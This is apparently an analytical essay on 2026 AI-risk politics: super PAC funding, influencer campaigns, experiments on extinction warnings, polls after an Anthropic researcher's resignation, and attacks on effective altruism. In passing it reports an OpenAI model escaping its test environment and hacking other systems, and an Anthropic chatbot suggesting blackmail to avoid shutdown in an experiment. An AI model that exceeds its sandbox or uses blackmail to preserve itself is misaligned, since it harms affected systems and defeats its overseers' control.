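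Leading the Future's network received $125 million from Brockman and his wife Anna, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and the firm's two founders, according to federal filings cited in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026). *AI safety money floods into political races* (Curi, 2026) reports that Brockman withdrew a planned second donation of $25 million, partly because OpenAI's staff revolted. Some of the network's money is harder to trace. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), summarising an investigation by The Intercept, reports that more than $30 million went through newly created Delaware companies. A watchdog alleges that this breaks disclosure rules.

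On the other side, Anthropic has given $40 million to Public First Action, and Amodei gave $1 million to the Public First network. Sledge (2026) notes in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that Anthropic barred the group from using its gift in elections. Public First Action nevertheless passed $24.3 million to three super PACs. If it respected Anthropic's condition, that money came from other donors, whom it doesn't have to name. A restricted gift can still help a campaign indirectly, by paying for work that would otherwise use up unrestricted donations.

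Curi reported that AI safety groups and individual donors had spent $48 million on candidates of both parties by mid-October. The total includes donations from researchers at OpenAI and Redwood, and from Guardrails Alliance, a group with support from tech workers that had raised $11.7 million. Leading the Future had paid out about $52 million in the filings Koltai examined, which probably run to about the same date. The totals are close, but the $52 million covers only one industry network.

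Meta began setting up its own political committees in 2025, and they concentrate on state elections. Innovation Council Action, which Sacks endorsed, planned to spend more than $100 million on Republicans, according to Transformer's *AI populism's safety problem*. Curi reported in October that the industry's side had spent less than its opponents expected.

| What the figure counts | Amount | Period | What it leaves out |
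|---|---|---|---|
| Safety groups and donors, spending on races (Curi) | $48m | To mid-October | The last three weeks of the campaign |
| Leading the Future, all disbursements (Koltai) | $52m | Probably to mid-October | Meta, Innovation Council Action and other industry groups |
| Both camps' super PACs, House and Senate races (Stan) | $79m | To 5 November | State races, direct gifts to candidates and nonprofits' campaigns |
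| Innovation Council Action, planned spending (Transformer) | Over $100m | The midterms | How much it actually spent |

Adding these rows together would count some money twice. Leading the Future transferred about $40 million of the money it disbursed to two affiliated super PACs, one for each party, which then bought advertisements. White warns in *Tech Influence Watch*, the tracker behind the $79 million figure, that donations, committees' receipts and election spending show the same money at different stages.

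Sledge found that the two networks spent $50.7 million in the primaries. The other $28 million or so of the $79 million came later, including about $10 million that Leading the Future spent on the general election. That leaves roughly $18 million for Public First and any smaller AI super PACs. In the most expensive contest, a Democratic primary in New York, Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a co-author of the state's AI safety law, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. On these figures, the safety side spent at least as much as Leading the Future in federal races.

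Leading the Future could have spent more. It reported $34 million in cash in October and ended the campaign with just over $20 million. Observers told Sledge that the industry had realised how unpopular AI had become.

Super PACs filed their final reports on 3 December, after all these totals appeared. The reports may reveal late donors, but they probably won't change the advertising totals much, because super PACs must report large purchases within a day or two. According to Political Wire's *Trump’s Super PAC Spent Nearly All Its Cash* (2026), President Trump's super PAC spent $471 million, about six times what all the AI super PACs spent in House and Senate races. PaidForPolitics' *Scorecard* puts outside spending at about $4 billion for the primaries and general election combined, so the AI groups accounted for about 2%.

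Even that 2% bought little discussion of AI. Koltai analysed more than 300 online video campaigns and found that the advertisements often didn't mention AI. Leading the Future funded one advertisement that praised a Utah Democrat for fighting "MAGA", Trump's movement, and another that called a Texas Republican a "MAGA warrior". Groups that Public First Action funded also tailored their messages to each party's voters. Such advertisements can help elect people who will write AI laws, but they can hardly have changed how much voters fear AGI.

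### The online campaign against safety advocates

Industry groups have said more about AI on social media. Writing for the publication Model Republic in September 2026, Johnston examined the backlash against AI safety advocates. He used AI tools and keyword searches to collect more than 10,000 posts on X and identify dozens of accounts that promoted the attacks. He sorted the posts into nine lines of attack, including claims that effective altruism is a "doomer cult", that AI safety belongs to the "woke left" and that existing liability law makes new regulation unnecessary.

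All nine had circulated before Coxon's resignation, and each became much more common immediately after it. Johnston concluded that accounts with ties to the White House, the AI industry and its political groups had produced or amplified much of the backlash. They included accounts connected to Leading the Future, Innovation Council Action and Andreessen Horowitz. In his view, the accusation that a well-funded network is manufacturing opinion "fits the accusers just as much as it fits their targets".

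His method is better at finding participants than at measuring their influence. He searched for people who were making these attacks, so his collection can't show what share of all criticism came from the industry. The timing is also weak evidence of coordination, because Coxon's post had 173 million views by then and critics would have reacted to it without instructions from anyone. Model Republic also has a side in the dispute, since it shares its social media accounts with the Midas Project, a group that scrutinises AI companies.

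Johnston acknowledges that some of the most active critics had no known ties to the industry. He names the commentators Brian Roemmele and Mike Adams, as well as Jim Stewartson, who is on the left and dismisses safety fears as industry hype. Stewartson and Leading the Future attack the same advocates for nearly opposite reasons, which makes a single coordinated campaign less likely. Johnston also accepts that many well-funded groups are trying to spread warnings about AI and that people should be sceptical of them.

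Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?*, published in November 2026, offers better evidence of payment. It traced shortened links in influencers' posts, many of which passed through a tracking address that appears to belong to Urban Legend, a marketing company that pays creators for clicks and sign-ups. Over more than a year, more than 80 influencers probably received money to promote articles about AI, and most of the articles were favourable to the industry. The investigation found at least two dozen such campaigns, and only three of the articles urged caution about AI.

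One post was marked as an advertisement and named Build American AI, a group connected to Brockman, Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. Other campaigns promoted articles by an adviser to Innovation Council Action. For most campaigns, the links show who handled the promotion but not who paid for it, and Urban Legend declined to comment. Many of the articles attacked OpenAI and Anthropic as "woke" or defended chip sales to China, so only part of this effort was aimed at fear of AGI.

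Safety groups recruit influencers too. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that they have approached the hosts of Veritasium, a science channel with more than 20 million subscribers, and Catherine Goetze, who posts tips on using AI. One of ControlAI's collaborations with creators was titled "This 17-Second Trick Could Stop AI From Killing You".

### Concentrated money on both sides

Weiss-Blatt is right that a few rich donors pay for most AI safety work, but the campaign against strict AI rules also gets its money from a small number of rich donors. All of the $125 million that Koltai traced to Leading the Future's network came from one married couple, one venture capital firm and the firm's two founders. Sacks, who condemned a "Doomer Industrial Complex", endorsed a group that planned to spend over $100 million of its own.

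If concentrated funding were enough to show that an opinion is artificial, it would discredit reassurances about AI as much as the warnings. But philanthropists have funded AI safety for more than a decade, and in 2025 they gave far more than either network spent on the elections, although most of that money went to research and training. Leading the Future began only in August 2025, so it can't have offset the warnings of 2023.

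Both camps also get money from the AI industry. Anthropic is the largest known donor to Public First Action, while OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and OpenAI's investors finance that group's main opponent. Researchers at OpenAI have donated to the safety side, against the network Brockman supports. Much of the money on both sides therefore comes from people who got rich from AI and disagree about how governments should control it.

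## Whether warnings make people more afraid

In experiments, people who had just read that AI could wipe out humanity rated AI as slightly more dangerous than people who hadn't. But nobody has shown that a campaign of warnings changed opinion across a whole country. Sacks's claim that donors manufactured public fear can be true only if the warnings they paid for frightened a great many people.

### Experiments with headlines and articles

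*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports the largest test, which consisted of three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain between February and June 2024. The researchers randomly divided participants into four groups. One group read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Another read about harms that AI already causes, a third read about its benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of The New York Times so that the texts would differ in subject but not in style.

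Participants then rated how likely AI was to cause, or be capable of causing, various outcomes. In the first experiment, people who had read about existential threats rated AI's capability of causing a catastrophe 0.28 points higher on a five-point scale than the control group did. In the third experiment, the difference was 0.25 points. The average would rise by 0.25 if a quarter of readers moved up one step and nobody else changed their answer.

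The table shows how much the existential headlines changed each rating, compared with reading nothing. The *P* value is the probability of a difference at least that large if the headlines had no effect. Hoes and Gilardi adjusted the *P* values because they tested 69 hypotheses, and about three would look significant by chance at the usual 5% threshold.

| What people rated | Experiment | Scale | Change | Adjusted *P* |
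|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability of causing existential harm | First | 1–5 | +0.28 | Below 0.01 |
| | Third | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability of causing immediate harm | First | 1–5 | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| | Third | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | Second | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
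| Impact of immediate harm if it happened | Second | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The headlines have a real but small effect on how capable people think AI is of causing existential harm. Someone can believe that AI could cause a catastrophe without being afraid of one. Hoes and Gilardi came to suspect that their capability question mixed up how likely a harm is with how bad it would be, so they later added separate questions. Some of the effect may also have little to do with extinction. In the first experiment, the same headlines raised the rating for immediate harms by 0.18 points, about two thirds as much as for existential harm, so some readers may have concluded that AI was more harmful in general.

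An experiment like this can overstate the effect of warnings in ordinary life, where people scroll past most headlines and forget many of the rest by the next day. It can also understate the effect, because the experiments measured only what five more headlines add. By 2024 the control group had already lived through a year of news about extinction, and anyone those stories had convinced could shift less.

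Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, gave 97 Americans a "Doomsday" packet of excerpts from three published articles on catastrophic risks and other major harms from AI. After reading it, people saw AI's effect on society less positively and had less confidence that testing could make AI systems safe. The result was inconclusive on the question closest to fear of AGI, whether humans might lose control of AI.

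The evidence that opinion about society shifted was very strong. Hou and colleagues calculated that their data were about 147,000 times more probable if average opinion had changed than if it hadn't. That ratio, called a Bayes factor, measures how sure one can be that opinion changed, and even a small change can produce a large ratio. The researchers also compared people only with their own earlier answers. For the Doomsday packet, no group answered twice without reading it, so some of the shift could come from people guessing what the study was about.

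Their main experiment tested whether describing AI in human terms changes people's opinions. Another 718 people read neutral articles about AI, some of which described AI systems as things that think and make decisions. This wording made little or no difference to most opinions. The content of a text about AI seems to affect opinions more than whether it makes AI sound like a person.

### Which warnings people find persuasive

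Campaigners' own research suggests that extinction is a poor choice of message. *From catastrophic to concrete* describes an October 2025 study in which the Seismic Foundation tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans. In each of 15 rounds, each person saw four randomly chosen messages and picked the most and the least compelling. Messages about jobs did best, and messages about children also did well. Existential risk had the lowest average score of the six themes, though it came fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

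This method ranks messages by how compelling people find them. A warning about extinction could frighten everyone who read it and still rank last if they found the others, such as the one about their children, more compelling. The result therefore doesn't conflict with the Zurich experiments.

Seismic explains the result by arguing that people defend themselves against reminders of death by dismissing them. This explanation fits those experiments less well. If that reaction were strong, Hoes and Gilardi's readers should have lowered their ratings or left them unchanged, but they raised them. Perhaps people accept that AI might be dangerous and then avoid thinking about it, which would also help explain why so few treat it as a priority.

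The paper also includes some evidence from outside the laboratory. Internet searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low throughout the period of the 2023 open letters. Searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until late August 2025, when the press covered the suicides of people who had confided in chatbots. Widespread alarm in 2023 would probably have led to some increase in searches, though a frightened person might not search for either phrase.

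Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) gives similar advice to campaigners. The firm ran focus groups with conservative and liberal men and women in July and August 2026. It concluded that the best case for safety rules begins with present problems such as jobs, data centres and harm to children, then moves to a recent incident in which an OpenAI model escaped its test environment and hacked other systems, including Hugging Face's, and ends with catastrophe. A campaign that follows this advice starts from worries its audience already has, so it is harder to claim afterwards that the campaign created the fear.

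### Whether talk of extinction crowds out present harms

Some critics accept that warnings change minds but object to where they direct attention. Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) argue in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper from AlgorithmWatch, that the focus on extinction "redirects attention and resources away from AI's concrete harms today". They trace the problem to a calculation in which even a 1% chance of extinction, multiplied by all the people who might ever live, outweighs any harm to people alive now. Anyone who sets priorities this way will always put discrimination, surveillance and working conditions second.

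If the argument held for ordinary readers, people who had just read about extinction would rate immediate harms lower than the control group did. In the Zurich experiments, they rated them higher in six of the seven comparisons. In the exception, from the second experiment, they rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower, a difference of borderline statistical significance that did not reappear in the third and largest experiment. Participants in every group also thought AI more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones.

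However, Loi and colleagues are mainly concerned with institutions, and a survey of readers can't settle what funders and governments do. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a research review, makes this point about the Zurich result and cites other scholars who argue that influential policy agendas can push documented harms out of view. Issues compete more directly in institutions than in one reader's mind, because a senator can hold only so many hearings and a funder has a limited budget.

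The evidence for institutional distraction is thin so far. Loi and colleagues point to $336 million that Open Philanthropy gave to alignment research, and to a fellowship it funded that placed Max Katz in the office of Senator Martin Heinrich in 2022. Heinrich later became one of four senators chosen to lead the Senate's work on AI policy. The placement shows that the network had access, but not that the Senate dropped work on present harms as a result. The grants may not have taken money from research on biased algorithms either, since a donor who hadn't funded alignment might have bought mosquito nets instead.

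*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) questions another version of the argument, that talk of extinction feeds hype and investment, which then draw attention away from present harms. It suggests a simpler explanation for the timing: ChatGPT attracted the investment, and faster development then made more people worry about extinction. Merve Hickok, who runs the Center for AI & Digital Policy, blames the fight over AI safety more than the fear itself. She told The Philadelphia Inquirer that money on both sides had polarised the field, leaving policymakers to embrace AI safety or push back against it while civil rights needed their attention.

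### A public talk at Harvard

Five headlines give only a weak version of the case for fear. On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares gave an audience at Harvard a much fuller one. Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has warned about superintelligence for years. He spoke for about 13 minutes on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then put counterarguments to him for 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions.

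Kestin and Soares surveyed the audience before and after the event. About 180 people came and 89 completed both surveys, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*. Only four were undergraduates, and about two thirds worked outside academia or had retired, so they weren't typical Harvard students.

The average estimate of the chance that AI will cause extinction or permanent disempowerment rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89 people, 54 gave the same answer both times, 29 gave a higher one and 6 gave a lower one, so the median's move from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range makes the change look bigger than it was. The effect depended heavily on how much people had already heard about the subject.

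| Familiarity with the arguments | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

Newcomers probably changed their views most because the arguments were new to them, but there were only 15 newcomers. The audience was also already worried. Before the talk, 93% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70% of US voters in a 2023 poll. The survey therefore can't show how the talk would affect someone who finds the idea of AI causing extinction absurd.

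Without a control group, we can't tell how much of the rise the talk caused. Some people change their answers when they see a question twice. Others may have agreed with the speaker out of politeness, although the survey was anonymous. Another 40 people answered only the first survey, and if many of them left early because they were unconvinced, the results from the 89 who remained overstate the effect. Soares was both the speaker and one of the two researchers. Organisers could fix most of these problems by inviting a random half of registrants to a first talk and surveying the other half at the same time, before they attend a repeat.

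Even if the talk caused the whole rise, changing a country's opinion through hour-long talks to 180 people at a time would be slow.

### Paid videos and what their view counts mean

Advocates are trying to reach far more people through online video. ControlAI's own YouTube channel drew just over 8,000 views in 2025 and 2026, The Philadelphia Inquirer reports. One paid collaboration with a creator drew 1.6 million views, and an episode of the science show SciShow that ControlAI sponsored drew 1.8 million.

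Other programmes pay creators to make their own material. The Frame Fellowship supports experienced creators for eight weeks, on condition that 60% of what they post in that time is about AI's impact on society. About a dozen took part in the round the newspaper described. Their posts can be about automation or extinction, and one fellow, Janet Oganah, posts mainly about work and jobs. The Future of Life Institute has funded 30 projects through a media programme it began the year before. The programme's application form gives a planned budget of $100,000 a month, or $1.2 million a year, which is about 0.2% of what the main funders gave to AI safety in 2025.

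People also click on videos for reasons that have little to do with the argument. Drew Spartz, who runs a YouTube channel about AI safety, made a video about an experiment in which one of Anthropic's chatbots suggested it could use blackmail to avoid being shut down. The video flopped at first, but reached 10 million views after he replaced "blackmail" with "murder" in the title. People can also make or host a warning without believing it. Hank Green, whose channel ran the SciShow episode, told the newspaper that he leaned towards thinking it "silly" that AI would kill everyone.

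A rough calculation suggests that such videos might barely move a national poll. The two ControlAI videos, Spartz's popular video and the trailer for *The AI Doc*, a documentary about the danger, have about 19 million views between them. If every view came from a different American adult, the videos would have reached 7% of American adults. If they made one in ten of those viewers worried, the national figure would rise by 0.7 points, too little for an ordinary poll to detect. The true effect of these four is probably smaller, since many viewers live abroad, watch twice or were already worried. But there are many other videos, and viewers talk to their friends. A campaign could measure the effect by advertising in some randomly chosen cities and polling people there and elsewhere.

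An average can also hide a strong effect on a few people. After someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's home, Chris Lehane of OpenAI blamed the rhetoric of "doomers". An online account in the alleged attacker's name had posted about Soares and Yudkowsky's book. Even if the attacker had read the book, that wouldn't prove it caused the attack, and polls can't measure effects this rare.

### September 2026 as a natural experiment

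Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced his resignation from Anthropic on the evening of 8 September 2026. He had spent three years, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. He wrote that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence". *An Anthropic Researcher Quit Over AI Extinction Risk* (Hopkins, 2026) reports that his post had 104 million views by the next day and that The Wall Street Journal covered it within hours.

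The story got more attention when Hubinger, who works at Anthropic, supported him. "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans," Hubinger wrote, and added that the company still had no plan for keeping superintelligence under human control. Axios reported that many people saw this as either a public relations disaster or marketing, weeks before Anthropic was due to sell shares to the public. Neither interpretation has much bearing on whether the public believed him.

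A sudden event like this can work as a natural experiment, in which people are exposed to something for reasons unrelated to their opinions. It helps that Coxon's post was unexpected, but it spread everywhere at once, so there is no unexposed region to use as a control group. Researchers can only compare opinion before and after the post, and they need answers to the same question from both times.

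Quinnipiac has asked whether AI will do more harm than good in people's day-to-day lives. Bloomberg Government's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) reported that 55% expected more harm in March 2026, up 11 points from the previous April. In Quinnipiac's poll released on 30 September, three weeks after the resignation, 53% did. If the second sample was about as large as the first, and weighting widened the margin of error as much as it did in CBS's poll, the true change since March was probably between a fall of 7 points and a rise of 3. Most of the rise in pessimism about AI therefore happened before anyone outside the industry had heard of Coxon.

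This question is about daily life, and a person could become afraid of extinction without expecting more trouble from AI at work or at home. Quinnipiac's finding that 73% are concerned about human survival is more relevant, but there is no matching figure from the spring to compare it with.

YouGov's long-running question asks about the end of humanity, but its April 2026 figures are broken down by party and YouGov's September figures by ideology, so the two can't be compared directly. Answers from the first week of September also can't reflect a post that appeared on the 8th. YouGov described concerns as "rising quickly" after its poll of 18–21 September, but it had already found fear of extinction rising in 2025, long before Coxon resigned.

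Several other things happened between the spring and autumn polls, any of which could explain a rise in worry. The break-in at Hugging Face gave people a real example of an AI system escaping its limits, and Engagious was using it to argue for safety rules weeks before the resignation. The midterm campaign was under way. Paul Christiano, a well-known safety researcher, joined OpenAI's board the day after Coxon's post and wrote that superintelligence without better alignment would probably mean a permanent loss of control. Axios noted that Americans had long been turning against AI because of jobs, power bills and data centres. Some of these things might have frightened people even if Coxon had not resigned.

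A poll that was already interviewing people on 8 September would separate these causes much better. People who answered on the 6th and the 10th would have lived through the same summer, and the main difference between them would be that week's news. A panel that interviews the same people repeatedly, as the University of Pennsylvania's did in 2026, could also show whether people who had read about Coxon changed their answers more than those who hadn't.

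### The charge that someone orchestrated it

A week after the resignation, Goertzel (2026), in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*, accused Coxon of taking part in an organised media strategy. Ben Goertzel is an AI researcher who has long wanted to build AGI and helped to popularise the term. He says Coxon belonged to the effective altruism movement before he worked on a leading AI model, and he objects to the popular story of a programmer who suddenly became afraid one day at work.

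Goertzel cites Coxon's past as evidence. In 2021 Coxon was a fellow at Newspeak House, a London "college of political technology" that has reportedly received money from effective altruist funds. In 2022, according to the Capital Research Center, he received a $20,159 scholarship from Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation. Goertzel concedes that the exact sum is "online gossip at this point", because records naming the recipients no longer seem to be public. He adds that 80,000 Hours has long advised people to take jobs at AI companies and change them from within, and that Coxon told TIME he hoped to do public communication next.

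If Coxon was already alarmed about AI before he joined an AI company, his resignation is weaker evidence that seeing the inside of one alarms people. But his earlier alarm doesn't show that anyone else planned the post, chose its date or arranged for Hubinger to support it. Goertzel infers coordination mainly from the timing and Coxon's connections, but Coxon had worried about AI for five years and could have chosen the timing himself. Goertzel also grants that Coxon's fear seems "heartfelt".

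Coxon anticipated the suspicion that Anthropic gained from his post. "This is not a marketing stunt," he wrote, and he reportedly left two months before his shares in the company were due to vest, which suggests he wasn't trying to profit from one. Neither point addresses Goertzel's view that a movement gained from the post.

A post can terrify millions of people without being orchestrated, and careful planning doesn't guarantee that it will change anyone's mind.

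### Whether the pattern fits an availability cascade

In 1999 the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein described how a small group could frighten a large public without persuading each person directly. They called this process an availability cascade. It starts from the availability heuristic, a mental shortcut in which people judge how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind.

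When a few people voice alarm about a danger, others who know little about it can take the alarm as evidence that the danger is real. Some repeat the warning because it wins approval, or because doubting it in public would make them look callous. Each repetition makes the danger easier to call to mind, so it seems more likely, and more people join in. Kuran and Sunstein call activists who understand this process and try to start it "availability entrepreneurs". These activists may be entirely sincere, and the process can spread true beliefs as well as false ones.

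The week of Coxon's post looks like the start of an availability cascade. An insider gave a vivid warning, a more senior insider confirmed it, the press repeated both, and a senator called for a ban. Spartz's remark that stories of AI disaster evoke "the most primal caveman emotion" describes the kind of appeal that availability entrepreneurs use.

National opinion fits the cascade theory less well. A cascade should produce a fast, self-reinforcing rise in worry, but Quinnipiac's figure for everyday harm didn't rise between March and September, and AI didn't overtake prices or health care among voters' priorities that autumn. Earlier polls support the theory more. Fear of extinction in YouGov's polls fell after the publicity of April 2023, as one would expect if a cascade had ended when the news moved on. But it had recovered by April 2026, five months before the resignation, and by then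 people had seen much more of what AI could do. A real incident makes a danger easier to imagine, just as repetition does, so we can't tell from rising worry alone which of the two was responsible.

Cascades can also stay within one part of society, because people mostly care about the approval of their own side. Worry has grown among liberals but not conservatives, which would fit such a cascade but would also fit distrust of the Trump administration. A pollster could test this by asking the same question of two random halves of a sample, one through a live interviewer and the other through an anonymous online survey. If liberals were voicing alarm partly to fit in, they should report more of it to the interviewer.

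## How beliefs about the scale of fear shape the debate

Politicians, AI researchers and voters act partly on their beliefs about how many other people fear AI. Safety campaigners tell them that most people do, while officials in the Trump administration blame the fear on one movement. Both sides can quote results from the November 2026 elections. But prices mattered most to voters, and where AI came up, the subject was usually data centres.

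### How a belief about others changes behaviour

A senator who thinks few voters care about superintelligence has little reason to spend months on a bill about it. An engineer who expects colleagues to laugh at the idea that AI could cause human extinction has a reason not to mention it. Both may be wrong about what other people think, but they will still act on what they believe.

Pluralistic ignorance occurs when most people in a group make the same mistake about what the others think. Often, most of them privately hold a view that they believe is rare. *Americans experience a false social reality by underestimating popular climate policy support* (Sparkman, Geiger and Weber, 2022) gives the example of college students, who overestimate how common and how popular drinking is among their classmates.

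The spiral of silence, which the German political scientist Elisabeth Noelle-Neumann described in 1974, can produce this mistake. People fear being isolated, so those who think they are outnumbered stop voicing their view. Others then hear the view less often and conclude that it is rarer still, so more of the people who hold it fall silent.

When worried and unworried people speak up at different rates, public debate can greatly misrepresent how many people are worried. If a share *w* of the population is worried, and worried people speak up at rate *a* and unworried people at rate *b*, then worried people's share of all speakers is *wa* / (*wa* + (1 − *w*)*b*). Suppose 60% are worried but only a fifth of them say so, while half of the unworried say what they think. Worried people then make up 12 of every 32 speakers, or about 38%, so a majority looks like a minority. If the two rates were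 swapped, they would make up 30 of every 38 speakers, or about 79%, and unworried people would have a reason to keep quiet.

### A measured parallel from climate policy

The best measurements of how people misjudge public opinion concern climate change. Sparkman and colleagues asked 6,119 Americans to estimate what share of the country worried about climate change and what share supported certain policies. They compared the estimates with Yale University polls from the same year, and used Yale's descriptions of the policies so that different wording could not explain the gap between the estimates and the polls.

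| What people estimated | Actual share | Average guess |
|---|---|---|
| Americans worried about climate change | 66% | 43% |
| Support for a carbon tax on fossil fuel companies | 67% | 37% |
| Support for wind and solar power on public land | 80% | 43% |
| Support for a Green New Deal | 66% | 38% |

About eight or nine in ten respondents guessed too low on each question, and people in every state and every demographic group did so on average. Some respondents probably had no idea and guessed 50%, which would pull down the average guess for anything popular. Those guesses can't fully explain the underestimates, because the average guesses were well below 50%.

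Republicans underestimated support by more than Democrats did, which fits a tendency to assume that others share one's own views. People who lived in more conservative places or followed conservative news also guessed lower. Another cause, according to earlier research cited by Sparkman and colleagues, is that beliefs about public opinion can lag decades behind actual opinion. The lag is most likely when opinion has changed recently and the law hasn't. General concern about AI in the United States fits that description, since it jumped in 2023 and Congress has yet to pass a general law on AI safety.

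Findings about climate change don't show that Americans underestimate fear of AI by 20 or 30 points. Climate change has been politically disputed for decades and its deniers are a well-known group, while many people have only recently formed a view about AI.

### What little is known about such beliefs on AI

There seems to be no published study of AI risk equivalent to Sparkman and colleagues' study of climate policy, which found that Americans underestimate public support. The nearest is the 2023 survey by Rethink Priorities, in which people slightly overestimated the small share of Americans who thought extinction from AI within ten years was at least moderately likely. However, people who are unsure tend to guess towards the middle, so they overestimate small groups and underestimate large ones. The survey therefore can't show whether Americans would also overestimate a concern that most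 people share. A pollster could test this by asking half of a sample whether they are concerned that AI could threaten human survival, and the other half what share of the country would say yes.

The research gap is wider for legislators. Sparkman and colleagues cite a study in which many congressional staff underestimated how popular limits on carbon pollution were in their districts. No comparable study seems to exist on fear of extinction from AI. The Punchbowl News survey of senior staff came closest, but it asked which issues would matter most in the midterms, not how many voters the staff thought were worried. Polls after the election suggest that the staff were right to rank AI low.

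There is some evidence that people who work on AI keep quiet about their concerns. *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) reports a survey by Movchan, a marketing agency, in which 82% said they had stayed silent in an internal meeting about a concern over safety, capability or accuracy because speaking up felt professionally risky. Asked why, 42% said they feared being blacklisted by the industry and 40% said they feared losing shares in their company. In the same survey, 72% said they would support a pause in developing AI's capabilities.

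Pluralistic ignorance could develop in a workforce like that, because most people would favour a pause but seldom hear a colleague say so. But these workers feared for their careers, which is different from thinking they were outnumbered, and Movchan's published results don't show what they thought their colleagues believed. A concern about accuracy may also refer only to a chatbot's arithmetic errors. The silence is also far from complete, since more than 1,000 employees of AI companies publicly backed pacing development in July 2026.

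### Majorities as a mandate

Campaigners quote polls to persuade politicians that acting on AI is politically safe, or could even win them votes. They have many results to choose from. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* reports that in early 2026, 65% of adults thought the government had done too little to regulate AI, and only 8% thought it had done too much. Matt Levendusky, a political scientist who works on the survey, said there were "real potential rewards" for whichever party could convince the public it had the right approach.

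It is hard to find a bill that can be traced to a poll about AI's dangers to humanity. The best-documented case of public opinion leading to a bill concerns electricity. A Gallup survey in May 2026 found that seven in ten Americans opposed an AI data centre in their own community, and data centres became a widespread issue in the election campaign. Republicans in Congress then proposed the Ratepayer Protection Act to stop households and small businesses from paying for the grid upgrades that data centres need. Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) describes the bill as a last-ditch attempt to reverse the politics of AI, although its supporters may also have wanted cheaper electricity for its own sake. The bill failed, and its sponsor, Senator Jon Husted of Ohio, lost his seat.

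Politicians may also change course without legislation. *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (Mills, 2026) reports that Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns, said the governors of Texas and Pennsylvania had both become more sceptical of data centres as the election approached. Mamo took this as a sign of growing public resistance, but he had not seen the governors' own polling, so he was guessing at what they believed about voters.

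Even an accurate poll gives a politician only limited guidance, because support for a measure such as a temporary ban on more powerful AI depends heavily on the alternative the pollster offers.

### The September 2026 campaign against effective altruism

After Coxon resigned from Anthropic, several officials in the Trump administration blamed the alarm on effective altruism. Forlini (2026), in *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, reports that the Department of War, the administration's name for the Pentagon, posted "Americanism, not effective altruism" in mid-September. Emil Michael, its under secretary for research and engineering, called the movement's ideology "dangerous" and "pretty dystopian". Pete Hegseth, who leads the department, objected to pressure on the armed forces rather than to predictions of extinction, accusing effective altruism of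 using "sanctimonious rhetoric" to force the military into submission.

The administration had other reasons to resist the warnings. It didn't want to lose ground to China, and it feared that slower development would cause a fall in the stock market, which AI companies had driven up. When Altman and Amodei gave their own warnings that month, Trump quickly rejected an international slowdown.

Effective altruists are easy to attack. In a 2024 survey of the movement, 70% of respondents leaned left, 69% were men and 75% were white, and their average age was 32. A politician can portray them as an out-of-touch elite and then claim that only they fear AI.

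Critics of the campaign argued that opponents of regulation were using culture-war language to discredit a much broader anxiety before it could lead to laws. Forlini adds that anti-AI feeling seemed to have grown since the attacks began, and cites Politico's finding that 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity.

That poll is good evidence that the worry extends far beyond effective altruism, but it doesn't show that the worry is growing, because a single poll can't show a trend. Politico's pollsters interviewed people on 13–15 September, when the campaign had barely started, so the attacks could since have made people more worried or less worried, or had no effect.

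### People who worry for other reasons

A truck driver who fears for his job or a parent who worries about chatbots may never have heard of effective altruism. Officials who treat concern about AI as a sign of belonging to one movement give such people a reason to keep quiet, especially Republicans who hear the criticism from their own side. These people might keep worrying but stop saying so, as the spiral of silence predicts. Forlini reports that some people feared the attacks would break up the political common ground quietly forming on AI rules.

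There seems to be no experiment on how hearing the word "doomer" affects people. A simple one would show a random half of a sample an official's attack on doomers, then ask everyone whether they are worried about AI and whether they would say so to a neighbour. This would show whether the attack made people less worried or only less willing to say they were.

The public may be receptive to attacks on people who warn about AGI. During the administration's dispute with Anthropic, Verasight asked Americans whom they trusted more to judge the safety of AI models. Overall, 30% chose the government and 14% chose Anthropic. Among Republicans the split was 38% to 9%, and Democrats also preferred the government. But people who distrust an AI company may be more afraid of what it builds, so discrediting the company could add to the fear.

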